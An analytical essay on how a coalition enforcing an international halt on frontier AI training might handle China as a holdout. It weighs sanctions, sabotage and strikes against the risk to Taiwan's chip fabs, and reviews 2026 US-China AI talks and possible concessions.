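Scher and colleagues would start with trade restrictions and other sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, or there is no time for them, Article XII of their draft allows "Protective Actions". Members could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The draft justifies this as self-defence under the UN Charter. A member that acts must publicly state its targets, its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

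Two of the draft's safeguards would fail if China did not join. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but that promise would not bind China. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States would be reviewing its own strikes if it were the Council's only member.

The trigger is also a problem, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Chinese labs passed 10^24 FLOP long ago, so every large lab in China would be a permitted target on the day the halt began. A coalition would need a much higher trigger for a holdout, perhaps a run above 10^27 FLOP or good evidence that a lab had handed most of its AI research over to AI. It would have to tell Beijing the trigger, and it could never be sure the trigger was low enough.

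### How China could answer each one at Taiwan

The embargo would already cover chips, so further sanctions would have to target other trade. Beijing could respond by quarantining Taiwan and forbidding it to sell advanced chips to the sanctioning countries. The coalition could do without new AI chips for a year or so, but it would feel the loss of phone and car chips much sooner.

Another drawback of harsh sanctions is that the coalition can't use them twice. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and the prospect of similar treatment is one reason for Beijing not to attack Taiwan. If the coalition had already frozen China's reserves over AI, China would have less to lose by attacking. The coalition would do better to sanction AI companies and their suppliers first, and save the financial measures in case China attacks Taiwan.

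An appeal to the Security Council would achieve almost nothing, because China has a veto there.

Hacking is easier to deny because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, large training runs often fail on their own. China could respond by hacking TSMC, but a coalition with 30 million H100-equivalents in use could withstand even a few months of ruined wafers. Hacking is therefore probably the forceful step whose consequences the coalition could most easily bear, though each side might misjudge how much damage its hacking would do.

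Seizing chips would work only outside China. Governments that host rented chips could cut Beijing off from about a million H100-equivalents. Beijing could also seize processors on their way out of Taiwan. If it took a tenth of the coalition's 6 million a year, it would make up the loss in about 20 months, unless the coalition stopped production first.

Missile strikes on Chinese data centres are the last step, and the coalition looks likely to lose far more chips in the exchange than it destroys. Suppose the strikes destroyed 350,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of China's stock. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads by the Pentagon's estimate, but it could retaliate without them. It could fire conventional missiles at TSMC's fabs and call this a proportionate attack on AI hardware, on land that it considers its own. If replacement fabs took two to five years, the coalition would lose between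 12 and 30 million H100-equivalents of new chips, or 34 to 86 times what it had destroyed. American plants might reduce that loss towards the end of the period.

A count of chips doesn't show how close the project was to superintelligence. A government that believed a Chinese lab was weeks away might accept the loss of every fab in Taiwan. But the strikes might not delay the lab for long, because China would still have nine tenths of its chips, the researchers would probably survive, and someone would surely have kept a copy of the model elsewhere.

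### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats of this kind already restrain the leading AI powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to dominate the others through AI, or risked losing control of its AI, should expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. Those rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and in the worst case bomb the data centres or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

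The argument depends on sabotage being much easier than defence. Data centres above ground can't be protected from hypersonic missiles, and burying one could take three to five times as long as building it normally. MAIM also needs no treaty, which is attractive when China refuses to sign one. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary moratorium: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

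MAIM could therefore be used to enforce a halt, but it assumes that each side has a dangerous project to lose. A coalition that had halted would have none, so Chinese saboteurs would have to look for other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories among the places where insiders could do damage. They also advise governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack need not kill civilians. That isn't an option for TSMC's main fabs, which are already in and around Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan.

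Beijing would take the coalition's threat seriously only if it thought the coalition could bear losing Taiwan's fabs. A halt would make that loss easier to bear, since existing chips would last about three years before many needed replacing. Packaging plants in the United States, usually discussed as insurance against a Chinese attack, would do more to make the coalition's threats believable.

### Why Iran and North Korea are poor models

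Scher and colleagues add Iraq to MIRI's examples of Iran and North Korea. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors.

Other countries could sabotage or bomb Iran and Iraq without risking nuclear retaliation from them, because neither had nuclear weapons. This was true of Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and of the bombing of Iran in June 2025. North Korea had already tested a bomb when the UN imposed the sanctions that the draft cites, and the sanctions did not make it stop. China itself is a closer precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, although China was poor and had no bomb until 1964.

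UN sanctions against Iran and North Korea also passed because China voted for them. If China were the target, no comparable outside power could complete the pressure on it. A centrifuge plant is also easier to single out than an AI project, which can use ordinary commercial data centres and move its model to another site overnight.

The parts of these cases that do carry over are discouraging. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Taiwan would be in Seoul's position. The 2025 strikes on Iran suggest that force may not settle the matter, since the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also showed that a country much weaker than China can use a chokepoint to harm the rest of the world.

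### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

If using force would do this much harm, the coalition has good reason to keep trying to get China to join the halt. American and Chinese officials started talking about AI in 2026, though about much smaller measures than a halt.

Trump and Xi met three times. In Beijing in May, Xi ranked Taiwan first among the issues between the two countries. Their economic teams discussed AI in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the time, Trump was still rejecting AI guardrails in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

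Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. A day later Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their word for AI in general, so the name overstates the dialogue's focus on superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This might matter more for Taiwan than the AI channel, but ChinaFile's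 *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the questions the summit left unresolved.

The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", a clear change from September. In the same interview, however, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for continuing the race.

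The Chinese account of the meeting comes from the state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xi calls for more coordination to keep AI under human control and tells the American side to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. Trump replies that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. American officials have used that wording for decades, and Beijing would prefer them to say that they oppose independence. But the remark came hours after Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

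*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quoted analysts who thought Trump had gained little from the three summits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on governing AI under the byline Qing Yuan. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November, in an extract about the challenges of global governance.

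*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that the essay may express only the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

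Later in the essay, Qing Yuan criticises unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and for forming exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. Qing Yuan says these practices have damaged trust between the major powers and blocked joint work on military AI and risk assessment. A coalition that denied China chips would be such a club. The essay is good evidence that Beijing could come to support limits on AI but would resent limits designed in Washington and enforced through Taiwan.

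### What the coalition could offer

The simplest thing the coalition could offer China is chips. MIRI wants to reward new members with access to supervised computing power for uses such as medicine. Suppose that China joined and received a million H100-equivalents a year in monitored buildings on its own soil, then expelled the inspectors after two years. If no chips wore out, it would have 7.5 million H100-equivalents instead of the 5.5 million it would have reached alone. With methods improving threefold a year, the extra chips would equal about three and a half months of research. The coalition could reduce this risk by placing the chips in third countries, or by fitting them with locks that disable them unless several governments keep approving their use. Both are among the options that Scher and colleagues mention.

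The coalition would give up little by making the offer, but Beijing may not want it much. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own supply.

A verified American stop would probably be worth more to Beijing, since it would remove the danger that an American lab reaches superintelligence first. But a coalition that has already stopped has given most of this away. It could still offer China more for joining than for staying out. As a holdout, China could receive visiting observers and published chip counts, while as a member it would get permanent inspectors in American data centres and a veto on the Executive Council, so that Washington could not loosen the rules alone. The coalition could also say that it would review its stop if China kept going, though that would make the stop less reassuring.

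Changing the halt's institutional form would also be a small concession. China helped found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026, and the *Qiushi* essay calls for putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Placing the halt's technical body under the UN, or locating some of its offices in Shanghai, would help Beijing present membership as something other than surrender.

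That leaves American policy on Taiwan. Washington could say that it "opposes" independence, slow its arms sales, or go much further and rule out defending the island.

### The case for and against trading Taiwan

Arguments for accommodating China over Taiwan are older than the AI race. In 2015 the political scientist Charles Glaser proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept a lasting American military role in East Asia. He argued that China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, and that the commitment could draw two nuclear powers into a war. Supporters of a halt could add that if superintelligence might kill everyone, including everyone in Taiwan, almost any concession that prevented it would be worth making.

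A more modest position is to promise Beijing nothing and stay out if war comes. Staying out would avoid the risk of nuclear escalation, and a halted coalition could tolerate the consequences better than a racing one, at least for the first few years. The coalition could still refuse to supply captured fabs. But if Beijing learned of the decision beforehand, it would expect to lose much less by attacking.

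The first objection to a trade is that it would hand over 23 million people who govern themselves. In recent polls by National Chengchi University, fewer than one in ten people in Taiwan have favoured unification, either soon or eventually. Guarantees of autonomy would do little to reassure them, because China promised in 1984 to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged until 2047, then imposed a sweeping security law there in 2020.

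A trade would also weaken deterrence elsewhere. Japan and South Korea would see that Washington had given up a partner under pressure, and they might leave the coalition or consider acquiring their own nuclear weapons. The halt depends on both countries because Japan supplies chipmaking chemicals and South Korea supplies memory chips.

A peaceful handover would be more likely than an invasion to leave Taiwan's fabs working, with most of their engineers still there, at least at first. If China received the fabs as a member of the halt, inspectors could stay. But the draft lets any member leave with a year's notice. It requires a departing state to give up or disable its AI clusters and chipmaking equipment during that year, and nobody could force a nuclear power to comply. If China left and kept the fabs, it would have a chip supply that could reach 13 million H100-equivalents a year, on top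 of its own.

I think the decisive objection to trading away Taiwan is that China could reverse its part of the bargain in a year, while the coalition could probably never reverse the transfer. Smaller concessions are easier to reverse, because Washington can resume arms sales or change its wording back, but even these can cause lasting trouble. In 1982, when it wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, the United States said that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. It tied the reduction to China's peaceful intentions and kept selling, and the two governments have argued about the promise ever since.

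The coalition could state in writing that its inspection arrangement with Taipei does not change the island's legal status. This concession would require very little of the coalition and take nothing from Taiwan, and it would answer an objection Beijing is bound to raise.

### Keeping chips separate from the island's status

A chip offer need not formally mention Taiwan. The published limits on H200 exports, for example, concern quantities of computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect new chip restrictions to strain the relationship, but the two governments kept talking about AI in November even though Washington had announced such restrictions three days before Trump met Xi.

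In practice, negotiations over a halt are hard to keep separate from Taiwan. The chips offered to Beijing would come from Taiwan, so Taipei could refuse the export permits, and Washington would then be tempted to press Taipei on Beijing's behalf. Xi also raises Taiwan when he meets Trump, whatever else is on the agenda. And if Beijing doesn't care much about the chips, American negotiators who badly want a halt will look for something it does care about, such as Taiwan.

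A coalition could keep Taiwan policy more firmly separate from the halt talks by giving Taipei a formal say over any chips made on the island. It could also supply China from South Korea or Arizona once plants there can package enough processors. If it announced its Taiwan policy before the talks, any later change would look like a concession made in exchange for a deal, and Congress could object. These measures would make such a trade politically harder, but a president could still link the two subjects in a private conversation.

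### Signs that China is moving from holdout to party

Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path to their treaty, which gives a rough way to measure how far the two countries have come.

| Stage in the draft | Progress by December 2026 | What would show real movement |
|---|---|---|
| Joint declarations and first steps in transparency | An understanding on human control of military AI, and a dialogue | A signed text, or a pledge not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals |
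| Secure channels and confidential disclosures | An incident channel, with unclear rules | China reports a serious incident, lists its large data centres or gives notice of a big training run |
| Negotiated limits and tests of verification | None | Beijing proposes a limit on training, or lets foreign inspectors try out monitoring on a Chinese cluster |
| A treaty in force | None | China moves its clusters into monitored buildings |

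Giving up something it values at home would make Beijing more convincing than anything said at a summit. It could order Zhipu to abandon its self-training model, or require state approval for every very large training run. A speech by Xi repeating *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival would be less convincing, but it would show that the warning had become more than one journal's opinion.

Other signs could mislead. A request for more chips "for safety research" could come from a country preparing to join the halt or from one preparing to race. Beijing might also take part in talks mainly to get export controls relaxed or to win a new phrase on Taiwan. The coalition could find out by offering a small joint inspection that involves neither chips nor Taiwan, such as a test of monitoring equipment on one data centre in each country. The coalition would learn something about verification if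 China accepted, and should keep planning for a holdout if China refused even that.
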